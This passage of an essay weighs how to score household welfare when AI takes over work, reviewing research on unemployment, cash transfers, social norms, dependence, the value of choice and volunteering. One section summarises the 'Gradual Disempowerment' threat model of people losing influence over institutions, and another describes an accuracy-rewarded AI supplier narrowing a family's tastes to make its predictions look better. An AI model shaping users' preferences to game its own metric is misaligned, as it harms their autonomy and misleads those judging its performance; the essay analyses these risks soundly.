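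An official who measures affect would conclude that losing the job did this person no harm, while one who measures life satisfaction would record the loss of a full point. More data won't resolve the disagreement, because both officials measured correctly. They disagree about whether a good life is one that feels good from hour to hour or one that the person living it judges to be good. Layard and De Neve use both measures, so they would have to decide how much weight to give each.

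The evidence from unemployment gives little reason to rank the earning household above the cash household if affect is what counts, but a strong reason if life satisfaction is, at least for people who want to work.

In the refugee camps, life satisfaction rose with cash as well as with work, so jobs do not always have the advantage on that measure. Depression and stress improved mainly with work. One possible reason is that the refugees did not much enjoy their free time, which included hours of sitting idle, so a short working day took little away from them. The cash relieved severe poverty, which people may think about when they judge their lives as a whole.

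### People who could afford to stop

In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, 85% to 89% of lottery winners kept working, which suggests that most people don't work only for the money. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American studies, where the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. If the 40,000 bundle were priced in dollars, $5.2 million would pay for it for 130 years.

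The smaller prizes are less informative. A prize of $400,000 would pay for the bundle for only ten years, so a typical Swedish winner aged 35 still needed a job. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or reduced their hours, which suggests they wanted less work but not none. Winners were more likely to stay in their jobs if work was central to their identity or they already found it rewarding.

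Lottery winners who keep working, like the refugees who worked for nothing, show that a job can be worth having when the pay hardly matters. Some winners may like to live on what they earn rather than on the prize, but the studies can't separate that motive from attachment to colleagues or fear of boredom. Unearned money doesn't seem to make people miserable, either. According to Bohmann and colleagues, studies of winners find that life satisfaction rises or stays the same. The findings on mental health are more mixed, and one study suggests that it may get worse.

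Comparing rich people who earned their money with those who inherited it tests more directly whether the source matters. In *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (2018), Grant Donnelly and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires. Among people with the same total wealth, those who had earned it were moderately happier than those who had inherited it.

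This is one of the few findings that compare people with equal amounts of money from different sources, but it is only a correlation. People who build successful businesses may have been more energetic and cheerful than average before they became rich. They may also have interesting work, which the heirs could have too if they wanted it. And few people make a fortune, so we can learn little from their pride about the pride of someone who earns 40,000 in a call centre.

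### Is cash alone enough?

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a review by Chan and colleagues, covers evidence on people who live without ordinary jobs or could do so, including the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and people supported by a partner. It concludes that purely material measures such as a basic income are "valuable but highly insufficient". It argues that cash doesn't replace the latent benefits of work, can leave people dependent on whoever provides it, and does nothing about the social pressure to have a job.

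The review stresses whether people chose their situation. Voluntary retirees generally do well, but the 20% to 30% of retirees who feel they were forced to retire have worse physical and mental health, even after researchers adjust for income and earlier health. In a study of mothers, having the role they wanted mattered more than whether they earned. Those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst off, doing worse even than those who worked mainly because they needed the money and would have preferred to be at home.

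This suggests that the cash household's welfare depends on why its members stopped working. If they took the money and gladly left their jobs, they are best compared with voluntary retirees. If an AI system replaced them and the cash was compensation, they are more like forced retirees. A metric that records only "no job, 40,000 a year" would score both cases the same.

People who are content without work may still lose something. Chan and colleagues cite studies comparing countries with different retirement ages, which find that early retirement damages memory and other mental abilities. A retiree could stay satisfied with life during this decline, and a score based on satisfaction wouldn't reflect it until it became distressing.

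The verdict on cash is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The review leaves out trials of basic income, mainly because most participants had jobs and so didn't fit its definition of people who don't work or don't need to. That is fair, since those trials can't show how people live on cash alone, but it means the verdict rests on groups who differ from basic income recipients in many ways. The unemployed have lost both a job and an income, while retirees are older and often feel they have earned their pensions. The review also doesn't cite the refugee trial, which is the best evidence for the verdict because it gave people without work either a paid job or the same money without one.

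The German results are consistent with the verdict, because cash can improve the life of someone who has a job without adequately replacing the job.

### Working and earning

The evidence strongly suggests that people who want a job are usually better off with one, even if they would have the same money without it. The effect appears in a refugee camp, after plant closures, and in studies that follow people for years. It is weaker or absent for people who are glad to stop working, and when wellbeing is measured by how people feel during the day.

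The case for earning itself is much weaker. If the members of the cash household did the same 1,600 hours of work as unpaid volunteers, they would have the same income, routine, colleagues and sense of being useful as the earning household. The refugees who turned down 200 taka to work for nothing give some reason to expect that this household would do about as well as the earning one. The best evidence that earning itself matters is the survey of millionaires, which can't rule out differences in personality.

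A wage might still matter as a sign that somebody needs the work. In Marienthal, however, the employment service had created many of the jobs for the people who took them, and the workers still felt more recognised. A wage seems able to have this effect even when it doesn't come from an ordinary employer, though we can't tell from the study whether the same jobs would have had it without a wage.

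How people see their income may also be hard to change from outside. Korinek and Juelfs hoped that a public story that humanity had earned its retirement could give people on a basic income some of the pride pensioners feel. Researchers in the refugee trial tried something similar on a small scale by describing the cash as payment for surveys, but the men who received it still ranked themselves lower in their families than before. The drop was small and may be due to chance. If the drop was real, the men had noticed that 450 taka was far too much to be paid for five minutes of questions.

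## Social norms and dependence: what the gap rests on

Nearly all the evidence that people do better with a job comes from societies where most people expect able-bodied adults to have one, an expectation researchers call the norm to work. If AI systems did most of the work, this norm might weaken, and the earning household could lose part of its advantage over the cash household even if nothing changed in either home.

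How much it would lose depends on why joblessness hurts. Some of the harm may come from breaking the norm, and some from losing Jahoda's other latent benefits. Most people who lose a job face both at once, so studies of job loss can't easily separate them.

### Retiring from unemployment

People who retire after a long spell of unemployment provide a better test. Their days and incomes stay much the same, but nobody expects them to have a job any more. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, used German surveys from 1984 to 2009 to follow 696 people who retired after at least two years of unemployment and about 2,100 who retired from a job. Their average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, was:

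| | Last interview before retiring | First interview after retiring |
|---|---|---|
| Retired from a job | 7.17 | 7.16 |
| Retired from long-term unemployment | 6.12 | 6.47 |

People who retired from a job gave up their routine and their colleagues, yet on average were as satisfied as before. Unemployed people who retired gained 0.35 points, although their incomes rose by only about 6%. This gain closed about a third of the gap between the groups. After adjusting for health, income and family circumstances, Hetschko and colleagues estimate that unemployed men with no earlier long spell out of work gained 0.41 points more from retiring than similar men who had jobs. For women, the difference was close to zero.

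Their explanation is identity utility, a concept from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton for the wellbeing people get from living up to the norms of their social group. A jobless man of 59 falls short of what people expect at his age. Two years later he may spend his days the same way without falling short, because he is now a pensioner.

Most of the remaining gap seems to have existed before these people's last spell of unemployment. When Hetschko and colleagues compared people's satisfaction with their own earlier answers, they found no lasting difference between those who had retired from unemployment and those who had retired from work. They conclude that the norm is "solely responsible" for the long-lasting harm of unemployment, because retiring didn't give anyone back a daily routine or colleagues. In their VoxEU column, they are more cautious and attribute "the major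 portion" of the long-term psychological harm to lost identity.

The cautious version is easier to defend, because retirement changes more than the norm. A pension lasts for life, while some unemployment benefits depend on a means test. Retirement also ends the search for work, although the study adjusts for that, and German rules let many unemployed people over 58 stop looking anyway. Among 258 people who still had jobs three years before they retired, average satisfaction was 6.31 in that year, 6.25 during unemployment and 6.61 in retirement. The last figure is odd, because if retirement had only removed a stigma, satisfaction should have returned to about 6.31. Perhaps their last year at work was already bad because they could see the redundancies coming.

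### When other people retire

The norm may also weaken for people who stay unemployed while others their age retire. *Why life gets better after age 50, for some* (van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues, 2022) tested this with men aged 50 to 62 in ten European countries. The earliest age at which they could draw a state pension ranged from 56 to 64, depending on country and year of birth. The researchers tracked the mental health of men who stayed unemployed past this age and compared it with that of unemployed men who had not yet reached it.

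Depression, defined as at least four of twelve symptoms, fell by 23 percentage points more among the men who had passed the age. The difference was 18 points in the first year or so and 37 points after four to five years. There was no sign of improvement before the men reached the age. Employed men, disabled men and women didn't benefit, which fits the theory if people put less pressure on disabled men and on women of that generation to have a job. The share of unemployed men who described themselves as retired also rose by 21 points, although none had a pension. Wachtel's *What happens when society stops expecting you to work?* reports a similar pattern in American data.

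The direction of this result is more believable than its size. At 50, unemployed men were almost 20 points more likely to be depressed than employed men, so a fall of 23 points would more than close the gap. A wider comparison group gives a fall of 15 points. The share of all men who had retired rose by only about 10 points, which seems a small change in other people's behaviour to have such a large effect. The official age may matter in itself, because men take it as permission to stop working.

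### Countries, neighbours and partners

If the norm causes much of the harm, unemployment should hurt more where the norm is stronger. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) combined 29 studies that followed people over time and found this pattern across countries.

Individual studies disagree, partly because they measure the norm differently. Roex and Rözer (2017), in *The Social Norm to Work*, used a survey question about whether unemployed people should have to take any available job or have the right to refuse. Unemployed men had lower wellbeing in countries where more people thought they should have to take it, regardless of the men's own views. The effect was strongest for the long-term unemployed. But Stam, Sieben and colleagues, in *Employment status and subjective well-being*, found no effect of the norm on unemployed men or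 women in 45 European countries. They measured the norm by the average strength of people's work ethic. Roex and Rözer criticise this measure because people don't necessarily impose the standard they set for themselves on others. Across countries the two measures correlate at only 0.05, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of the norm.

How much unemployment harms people may depend more on those around them than on their country. Chan and colleagues describe a British study in which unemployment did less harm to people whose partners, other adults at home, or others of the same sex in their region were also out of work. According to an earlier version of the paper by van de Kraats and colleagues, the economist Andrew Clark found that unemployment did not harm British men of prime working age in areas with at least 20% unemployment. In Switzerland, the gap in wellbeing between people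 with and without jobs was smaller in regions where fewer voters supported cutting unemployment benefits.

Hajdu (2020) found no such protection in European data. He attributes this to high unemployment also making it harder to find another job, which makes the local unemployment rate a poor measure of the norm. Chan and colleagues also note that job loss raises the risk of death more where unemployment is high, and that people there who still have jobs can become less happy because they fear losing them.

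The norm can't explain everything, though. The villagers of Marienthal struggled with their free time even though many of their neighbours were also jobless. Work improved the Rohingya refugees' mental health more than cash did, even though none of them could legally take a formal job. Poverty made life worse in both places, and the refugees may have brought the norm with them from Myanmar. Still, lacking work was evidently harmful even where many others lacked it too.

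The norm probably accounts for a good part of the harm to men, especially older men and those who have been out of work for years. The evidence for women is much weaker, though this may change as more women reach their fifties after a lifetime of paid work.

### Whether the stigma would fade

Suppose that the cash household is 0.4 points less satisfied with life than the earning household, and that 0.3 of this is due to stigma. Over twenty years, a constant gap adds up to 8 point-years, where a point-year is one point of life satisfaction for one year. If AI systems replace nearly everyone and the stigma fades evenly to nothing over the first ten years, the total is 3.5 point-years. An official who applied the 0.4 from today's surveys to all twenty years would estimate a loss more than twice as large.

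If the harm comes from stigma, changing the norm may also be cheaper than creating jobs. Lowering the pension age could help unemployed men who never draw the pension, based on evidence from van de Kraats and colleagues. Job programmes, however, could harm people who don't get a place. The same researchers warn that requirements to train or search for work may strengthen the norm and so harm those who still can't find a job. A score that covers only the participants would miss this harm.

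However, AI may not replace all workers at once. If it takes over translation but not plumbing, most people will still have jobs and will probably still expect others to have them. Chan and colleagues expect this norm to persist if displacement is uneven. The norm would also keep some of its justification, because people with jobs would still be supporting people without them. A translator who loses all paid work at 50 and can draw a pension at 65 would bear the full 0.4-point gap for fifteen years, or 6 point-years, even though people might stop caring about jobs a generation later.

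A score should count the harm from neighbours' disapproval in full, even if the disapproval is unfair. Unfairness is a reason to tackle the prejudice instead of rewarding people who escape it. The size of the loss depends on how many people AI displaces and how quickly attitudes change in response. Both have to be forecast, because we can't work out either from today's gap between people with and without jobs.

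### Living on someone else's money

The cash household has a reason to worry even if nobody looks down on it. Whoever provides everything it has could stop.

Marriage offers some evidence about this kind of dependence. Chan and colleagues cite research in which financially independent women were more likely to leave unhappy marriages, but no more likely to leave happy ones. Having their own money meant they could leave, though most of them never needed to. Men who depended entirely on their partners' income reported more distress than men in couples where both partners earned about the same.

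Dependence can cost the most when a marriage ends. After divorces at 50 or older, women's standard of living fell by 45% on average and men's by 21%, largely because many women had given up years of paid work to bring up children. Falls of that size would reduce the 40,000 bundle to 22,000 for a woman and 31,600 for a man. A metric based on household consumption would have given them the same score while they were married.

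A whole population can be in a similar position. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. These jobs were secure, with higher pay and lighter workloads than jobs at private firms. Public employees in Arab countries reported being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees, and many young people preferred waiting for a government job to taking a private one. Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that state-provided jobs can support high wellbeing.

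After the oil price fell sharply in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private jobs, but many would accept only wages close to what the state had paid, and some lacked the skills firms wanted. When people objected to cuts in subsidies on necessities, governments often restricted civic freedoms and increased repression. A survey of life satisfaction a few years earlier would have given little warning of these problems.

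The Gulf example is evidence against the idea that earning itself protects people. These citizens had jobs and salaries, so by most definitions they had earned their income. But the money came largely from oil, and a government that doesn't need its employees' work can cut their pay without losing much. A wage from a single employer who doesn't need the work therefore provides little more protection than a grant. A nurse who could work for any of a dozen hospitals is much safer, because several employers need the work.

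### When people are no longer needed

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend this concern to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that states and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people. Governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and companies rely on them as workers and customers. These needs give people some influence even between elections, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and workers can strike.

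As AI systems take over these roles, people gradually lose this influence. A ministry that replaces its clerks with AI saves money, and so does a company that replaces its designers. People can still vote and shop, but institutions have less reason to respond to them. Losses in one area also make losses in others more likely, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent, because people would have lost the means to reverse it.

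Pensioners are a counterexample. They do little paid work, but politicians in many democracies are careful not to upset them. This shows that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. It is less clear that votes would protect a society in which hardly anyone's labour was needed, because today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and who can strike or refuse orders. Norway is a more encouraging case. It has had great oil wealth for decades and remains a democracy, but its democratic institutions were well established before it found oil.

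Ownership could also replace work as a source of influence. If citizens held shares in AI companies, as some proposals for spreading the gains from AI suggest, they would have a claim to the profits even if nobody needed their labour. But millions of small shareholders rarely control a company, and their property rights would depend on the state enforcing them. A fund that paid dividends but gave citizens no vote would leave them in nearly the same position as the cash household.

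A more hopeful reply is that AI systems could help ordinary people defend their interests, for example by checking what officials do or by organising voters. If the systems reliably do what their users want, it is not obvious why people would lose control. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a company or country that keeps people in charge of its decisions may fall behind competitors that don't, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. How serious this is depends on whether governments can agree on limits and enforce them, which can't be determined from the economics of work.

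Even if the argument is right, it gives little support for valuing earning itself. Workers in the pretend office earn their money, but they have no more bargaining power than people on a basic income, because a strike there would not disrupt anything anyone depends on. The argument supports keeping people in roles that institutions depend on, or giving them rights that are hard to take away.

### Scoring a supply that could stop

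A snapshot score uses only what people have this year, so it gives a secure income the same score as an equal income that may disappear. A score of expected outcomes over time can reflect the difference, because it multiplies what people would have in each possible future by the probability of that future and adds up the results over many years.

Suppose that three households each have 40,000 this year, and that each would have 15,000 a year if its income stopped. The first earns its money and has a 5% chance each year of spending that year out of work. The other two live on cash from a public fund, which might end the payments for good. If the chance of this is p each year, the household can expect the following in year t:

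15,000 + 25,000 × (1 − p)^t

| Household | Risk each year | This year | Expected yearly average over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning | 5% chance of a year out of work | 40,000 | 38,750 |
| Cash from an insecure fund | 2% chance that payments end for good | 40,000 | 33,600 |
| Cash from a secure fund | 0.2% chance that payments end for good | 40,000 | 39,200 |

The earning household ranks well above the one with the insecure fund, although the score gives no credit for earning. The household with the secure fund ranks slightly above the earning household. Jobs also carry long-term risk. If there were also a 2% chance each year that AI would permanently end demand for the earner's skills, and nothing replaced the lost wages, the earning household's average would drop to 32,600, the lowest of the three.

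Surveys of life satisfaction may capture part of this risk because people worry about the future. Hetschko and colleagues cite evidence that people who have been unemployed remain less satisfied after finding work mainly because they fear losing it again. But people don't always worry about the risks they face. *The mental health of female and male homemakers* (Kröner, Mazrekaj and colleagues, 2025) used Dutch records and found that men who became homemakers had similar mental health to when they were working. Many of them may have been in secure and happy marriages, but data on their mental health don't measure how much worse off a divorce would leave them.

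The probabilities are hard to choose, because nobody has data on how often an AI-run system of provision fails or changes hands, and the officials or companies that run one have an obvious reason to call it safe. The result depends on the time horizon too. Over five years instead of thirty, the insecure fund averages about 38,500, almost as much as the job. An expected total also treats a 2% chance that every household loses its income as no worse than the certainty that 2% of households do. Many people would think the first case much worse, because in the second the other 98% could help.

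Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person always treats them kindly. On this view, the score still leaves something out, because the cash household would be worse off under a fund that could cut it off at will, even if there were no chance it ever would. That would be a reason to value independence for its own sake, and a legal right to the payments, backed by courts and votes, might provide that independence as well as a wage could.

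## Does choosing add anything to getting what one would have chosen?

A legal right to provision can stop anyone from cutting a household off, but it doesn't determine who chooses what the household gets. The delivery household already gets exactly what it would have bought, including impulse purchases. The cash household spends Saturday morning shopping and comes home with the same goods.

People usually defend choice on the grounds that they know their own needs better than a supplier does, so choosing gets them the right goods. If we assume the supplier predicts perfectly, choosing loses that advantage. Two other defences remain. People may like choosing, in which case the delivery household misses a pleasure that researchers can try to measure. Choosing may also make a life a person's own, a quality Sen thought was missing under his perfect planner.

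The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made the last idea more concrete in a 1986 lecture, *The Significance of Choice*. He wanted to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more certain to like one she had picked, because his choice would reflect his feelings about her. He also noted that where people normally decide something for themselves, taking that decision away from one person marks them as incapable. That insult would fade if everybody lived on deliveries, but the anniversary present would still mean less if he hadn't chosen it. Like Sen's point about refused options, this probably matters for only a small part of the 40,000 bundle.

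Perfect prediction is also harder to define than it sounds, because making choices changes people. Someone who shops for a year may get to know a fishmonger and start cooking squid. The system could deliver what this person would buy today or the different goods they would buy after a year of shopping.

### What people give up in order to decide

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured how much people value making a decision, apart from the money that depends on it. In each pair of participants, one player had the right to choose between two projects, one better suited to each player, and to decide how much effort to put in. More effort raised the chance of success but cost more. This player could keep the decision or hand it over, and had to state the minimum effort the other player must make for the handover to go ahead. The rules rewarded honest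 answers, so the stated minimum showed the level of effort at which keeping the decision and handing it over seemed equally good to the player.

Each of those options is a gamble, with its own payoffs and chance of success. Later in the experiment, the researchers offered players the same gambles as plain lotteries, with nothing to decide, and asked for the smallest sure sum they would accept instead of each one. Someone who cared only about payoffs would value the two lotteries equally. If a player values the lottery from keeping control at 150 and the lottery from handing it over at 175, that player required an extra 25 to give up the decision, so having the decision was worth 25 to them. Attitudes to risk can't easily explain the difference, because they affect the value of both lotteries. Concern for the other player can't easily explain it either, because the lotteries included that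 player's payoffs.

The average gap was about 17%, as in this example, and larger when more money was at stake. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023, *Data for: "The intrinsic value of decision rights"*) repeated the experiment and got very similar figures for individuals. They also tested teams, which are more like households. On average, teams valued control about as much as individuals did, but teams that argued valued it much more than teams that agreed easily.

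If the 17% applied to shopping, a household would accept about 34,300 worth of goods it had picked in place of 40,000 worth of deliveries. The 17% is almost certainly too high for shopping, because participants made a few unfamiliar decisions in a laboratory, while a household makes thousands a year and finds many of them tedious.

*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested three motives for paying to keep control, in France and Japan: independence from others, power over them, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. An AI system may therefore disappoint people as much as a human planner would, since in both cases the result doesn't depend on them. If people mainly disliked interference from others, they might not mind a machine.

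Other experiments show a preference for choice, though often a modest one. *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2020) describes a study by Leotti and Delgado in which one box paid out directly and another led to a further choice between two boxes. The average payoff was the same, but 64% of participants preferred the extra choice, compared with the roughly 50% expected if nobody had cared. Szrek and Baron found that people would pay more for identical insurance policies when they could choose among them than when they were assigned one.

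In their first experiment, DeCaro and colleagues had 79 students play trainee salespeople. In some rounds a simulated manager encouraged them to decide for themselves, and in others the manager told them what to do and made them repeat the round until they obeyed. Payoffs were the same in both conditions and didn't depend on what the students did. Students were more satisfied with gains when they had chosen, but choice made no difference to how they felt about losses. Some of the effect may come from the manager's rudeness, and an AI delivery service needn't be rude.

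In a second experiment, most participants gave up choice when keeping it meant much lower pay or risked a loss. So people seem to like choosing, but many would trade it for a moderately better bundle. A metric could include a pleasure of that size without much difficulty. Scanlon's anniversary present is a harder case, because what someone will pay to choose it doesn't show whether choosing is pleasant or matters for some other reason.

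### Retirement and motherhood

Outside the laboratory, people who had a say in large decisions usually do better than people who didn't. The review by Chan and colleagues relies heavily on this pattern, especially among retirees, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to choice.

Hansson, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Retirement as risk or relief?*, followed Swedes in their sixties and early seventies through nine yearly surveys, starting with 5,913 people. About two-thirds of those who retired said they had freely chosen when, 28% said they had some choice and 6% said they had none. Life satisfaction was 0.44 standard deviations lower for each step down this three-point scale.

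Most of that gap seems to have existed before anyone retired. Going from work to full retirement widened it by only about 0.12 standard deviations per step, by the study's estimates. People with less choice also had more illnesses, and illness can force someone out of a job and make them unhappy. Chan and colleagues report that mental health declines more when people are pushed into retirement than when something attractive draws them into it, but poor health is one of the things that push people into retirement.

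Hansson and colleagues think people forced to retire late are more often forced by pension rules than by illness, which makes the oldest retirees a somewhat better test. Those forced to retire at 69 became more depressed and their quality of life fell, which suggests that being forced does some harm of its own. But the study found no statistically significant sign that being forced to retire was worse at 69 than at 61, so the difference between ages may be due to chance.

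The finding that mothers do best in the role they want has similar problems. ASU Now's *To work or not to work* (2017) reports that most of the more than 2,000 mothers surveyed were well educated, so the finding may not hold for mothers with fewer options. Mothers who wanted a job but stayed at home most often did so because of the cost of childcare. Some of them may have been unhappy because they were short of money, and unhappy people may also be more inclined to wish for whatever they don't have.

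In *Doing what she thinks is best*, a study of 1,141 American families, up to 71% of mothers did not have the work situation they preferred. Another analysis of data from the same project adjusted for mothers' earlier depression, which partly addresses the problem that unhappy people may want change. Mothers without jobs were more depressed only if they wanted one. But mothers in good jobs were less depressed than mothers in bad ones whether or not they had wanted to work, so getting what one wants isn't all that matters.

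Even if selection explained none of these results, they wouldn't show that choosing something is better than being given exactly what one would have chosen. The studies of mothers compare women who have what they want with women who don't. A mother who loses her job the week before she meant to resign counts as having what she wants, though she didn't choose it. The delivery household would count as a perfect match too. The retirement studies do measure whether people chose to retire, but those who were forced out mostly left at a time they wouldn't have picked. To isolate the value of choosing, researchers would need to compare people who all retired on the date they preferred, some by their own decision and some because an employer happened to impose that date.

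### Cash against goods in kind

Aid agencies have tested something closer to the delivery household by randomly giving some poor families cash and others food. In standard theory, a family that would have bought 50 worth of rice but receives 30 worth buys the other 20 itself and spends the money it saved on something else. It ends up with the same goods as if it had received 30 in cash, so it should be indifferent between the two. Food leaves the family worse off than cash only if the parcel contains more of something than the family would have bought. The perfect delivery never does, so on this theory the household loses nothing.

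The trials mostly support this for goods. Leight and Gentilini (2025), in *Cash, Food, and Vouchers*, reviewed about twenty years of research and found few meaningful differences in what families consumed, ate or owned. In Mexico, where families would have bought most of the food anyway, cash and food generally had the same effects on consumption and nutrition. But we can't tell from these outcomes whether people valued being able to choose.

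Refugees in Kenya who received money they could spend only on food reported lower wellbeing than those who could spend it on anything. They were also more likely to resell food in an informal market, which suggests that the restriction left them with more food and less of other things than they wanted. Their lower wellbeing could therefore be due to the missing goods rather than the loss of choice itself.

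*The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* (Shapiro, 2019) reports another, more informative Kenyan trial. It compared cash with programmes of equal cost that provided farming advice, subsidised farm supplies or gifts of poultry. Recipients first said how much cash each programme was worth to them, and a random draw then decided what they got. Six months later, people who had received the option they valued most were no better off than the rest, either materially or psychologically. Cash had about the same overall effects as the programmes, but its recipients felt more autonomous and more respected.

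The result is a problem for the usual defence of choice, because people's own valuations did not identify what would help them most, at least within six months. It also shows that autonomy can rise while other measures of wellbeing do not change. An official who looked only at consumption or psychological wellbeing would have rated the options equal, but would have preferred cash after counting autonomy.

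Giving people goods sometimes works better than giving them cash. In Ecuador and Yemen, food increased the calories people consumed by more than cash did. Food also keeps its value when prices rise sharply, and it may be the only thing that helps where war has left shops empty. But cash is cheaper to deliver. In Ecuador, delivering a $40 transfer cost $2.99 in cash and $11.46 in food, though cheap automated logistics could shrink that difference.

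Many recipients also prefer food. *The Form of Transfers* (2024) cites a survey of 1,200 rural households in nine Indian states, in which two-thirds of households preferred food to cash. Leight and Gentilini add that many of these households feared cash would not be used well. Most beneficiaries of an Ethiopian programme wanted at least part of their payment in food, particularly when prices were high. Families who lived near markets or had enough to eat tended to prefer cash.

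Who provides the goods may matter too. In one study, recipients in Kenya and the United States preferred cash to food when the help came from a charity, but were indifferent when it came from the government. Scanlon's point about insult may explain the difference. A food parcel from a charity can imply that the recipient would waste the money, whereas people may see a government ration as something they are owed.

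### When choosing is a burden

Psychologists have long argued that too many options can discourage people from choosing at all. In the best-known experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table of either 24 jams or 6 in a Californian grocery shop. More shoppers stopped at the larger display, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

Later research suggests that this is a special case. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 published and unpublished experiments and found an average effect of almost exactly zero. More options did harm in some studies and helped in others. A 2015 meta-analysis by Alexander Chernev and colleagues explained some of this variation. Large selections cause trouble mainly when the options are hard to compare, the decision is difficult, or people don't know what they like.

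Even if choice overload were universal, it would be a weak argument for delivering goods to people without asking them to choose. The experiments compare long menus with short ones, so they could justify an AI system that narrows 24 jams to 6. They don't compare choosing from 6 jams with being given a jar that somebody else picked.

Painful decisions are a more serious problem. Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Iyengar interviewed American and French parents who had lost a baby after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents, who had made the decision themselves, were more tormented by what had happened than the French parents, whose doctors had made it. There were few interviews, and the two countries differ in many other ways, but laboratory participants who imagined a similar decision also felt worse if they had to make it. Yet they were reluctant to give the decision up. A metric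 that counted only feelings would favour taking such decisions away from people who want to keep them.

In an American survey that Wendy Levinson and colleagues published in 2005, 52% of people preferred to leave the final decision about their medical treatment to a doctor, but 96% wanted the doctor to offer them options and ask their opinion. Many people seem happy to let someone else decide, as long as they are consulted first.

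### Handing over a decision and losing it

Suppose two households receive the same perfect deliveries. One signed up for the service and can cancel at any time and take its 40,000 in cash instead. An official enrolled the other, and it can't leave. The first household has at least chosen the arrangement, and it can cancel if its tastes change in a way the system fails to notice or if the supplier starts substituting cheaper brands, whereas the second depends on the predictions staying good.

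A right to cancel can be worth very little. If the household gets nothing when it leaves, it will stay however bad the deliveries become. To use the right well, it also needs to know what the system is doing on its behalf and to have an alternative. After ten years of deliveries, the local shops may have closed and nobody at home may remember how to plan a week's meals. Each family that signs up takes some business away from the shops, so free choices can remove the alternative for families who never wanted the service.

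Some people want a decision to be hard to reverse. A gambler who asks a casino to refuse them entry would gain little from a ban they could lift the same night, and the Indian households that worried about misspending cash had a similar reason to prefer rice. Such people can still control the arrangement if they set its terms in advance, for instance by requiring a month's notice before they can switch from rice back to cash. If an official instead decides that the households lack self-control and sends rice without asking, they may eat the same meals, but they have not delegated the decision to the official.

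### Wants that a system helps to create

So far the system has predicted the household's tastes without shaping them. But a system that supplies everything a family eats will also influence what the family likes. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that this undermines the usual way of measuring welfare. Economists treat choices as evidence of what benefits people, which works only if the choices are reasonably independent of whatever is being evaluated. A system can become very good at satisfying wants that it has created, strengthened or narrowed.

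A system can narrow people's preferences without anyone intending it. Suppose a family likes ten dinners and the system correctly predicts which one they want 80% of the time. If its developers reward accuracy, training may lead it to send the three most predictable dinners more often. The family gradually stops thinking about the other seven, and accuracy rises to 98%, partly because the family now has fewer dinners in mind.

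Whether the family is worse off depends on which tastes count. Suppose it would rate the two menus as follows, out of 10:

| | Ten dinners | Three dinners |
|---|---|---|
| By its original tastes | 8 | 6 |
| By its new tastes | 6 | 8 |

If the metric always uses the family's current tastes, its score is 8 both before and after the change, so the family seems no better or worse off. The family has lost 2 points by its original tastes and gained 2 by its new ones. Observing the family's choices can't settle the matter, since each choice reveals only the tastes the family has at the time.

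Ruan would instead ask about the conditions in which people form and satisfy their wants. People should have real options, understand the consequences, be able to refuse or leave, remain free to change their aims, and have a say in how the system is run. On this account, satisfying an induced want is worth less than satisfying one that a person holds knowingly, endorses on reflection and could still revise. Agency then counts partly for its own sake and partly because choices made without it are weak evidence of welfare.

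The paper is conceptual and doesn't offer a way to measure any of this. The distinction is also hard to draw, because nobody forms their tastes alone. Parents persuade children to like vegetables, and friends persuade each other to like opera. These influences usually seem acceptable when the person could resist them and wouldn't feel cheated on learning how they worked. But a sufficiently persuasive system could also make people endorse what it had done, and the family might sincerely say that it had always preferred three dinners.

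Researchers could also ask family members how much they enjoyed each meal, or follow similar families that had received cash from the start. Giving the delivery household a month's money and seeing what it bought would be less useful. If its tastes had already narrowed, it would probably buy the same three dinners, and the system's developers could cite those purchases as proof that the deliveries had always been right.

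## Volunteering, and what is lost when the help is no longer needed

The neighbours' household gets 6,000 of its 40,000 bundle from people on its street, who mind the children, mend the gutters and cook meals for free. If a machine did all this equally well, the household would have the same bundle and the neighbours would have their evenings free. Whether anyone would be worse off depends on what the neighbours gain from helping and whether the household cares who helps it.

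### Hours multiplied by a wage

Gross domestic product leaves out most volunteering because nobody pays for it. Statisticians who want to count it usually estimate its replacement cost, which is the hours worked multiplied by the wage of someone paid to do the same work. The neighbours' 400 hours a year, at 15 an hour, come to 6,000. The main alternative, opportunity cost, uses the wage the volunteer could have earned instead. A surgeon who serves soup for an hour adds a kitchen assistant's wage to the total under replacement cost and a surgeon's wage under opportunity cost.

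Data on volunteer hours come from surveys, and the International Labour Organization's *Volunteer Work Measurement Guide* helps countries add suitable questions to their labour force surveys. The results often go into a satellite account, which extends the national accounts without changing GDP. The latest Canadian release, *Non-profit institutions and volunteering* (Statistics Canada, 2026), covers non-profit organisations in every quarter up to the end of 2025, but volunteering only in 2018 and 2023. A sudden collapse in volunteering could therefore go unmeasured for years. UK official statistics underrepresent the voluntary sector as a whole, according to *The Role of NPISH Measurement Improvements in Developing a Voluntary Sector Satellite* (Gillan, Spowage and Crummey, 2025).

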